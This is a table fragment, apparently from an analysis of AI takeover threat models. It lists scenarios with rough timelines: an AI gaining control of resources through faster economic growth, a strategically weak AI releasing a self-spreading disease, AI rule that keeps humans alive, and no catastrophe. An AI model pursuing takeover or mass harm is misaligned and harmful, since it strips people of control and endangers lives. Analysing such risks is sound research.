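| Gradual growth through business | AI starts with 1% of the world's resources and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 10% | About 28 years, if control requires half of all resources | Later, or never if people keep enough to live on |
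| Fatal blunder | An AI that is bad at strategy releases a disease that spreads by itself, although it still needs people | Negative if it happens before parity | About the same |
| Rule without extinction | An AI takes over but has a lasting reason to keep people alive | 1 year | Never |
| No catastrophe | Compatible goals, effective limits or a stable balance between rival AI systems last indefinitely | Never | Never |
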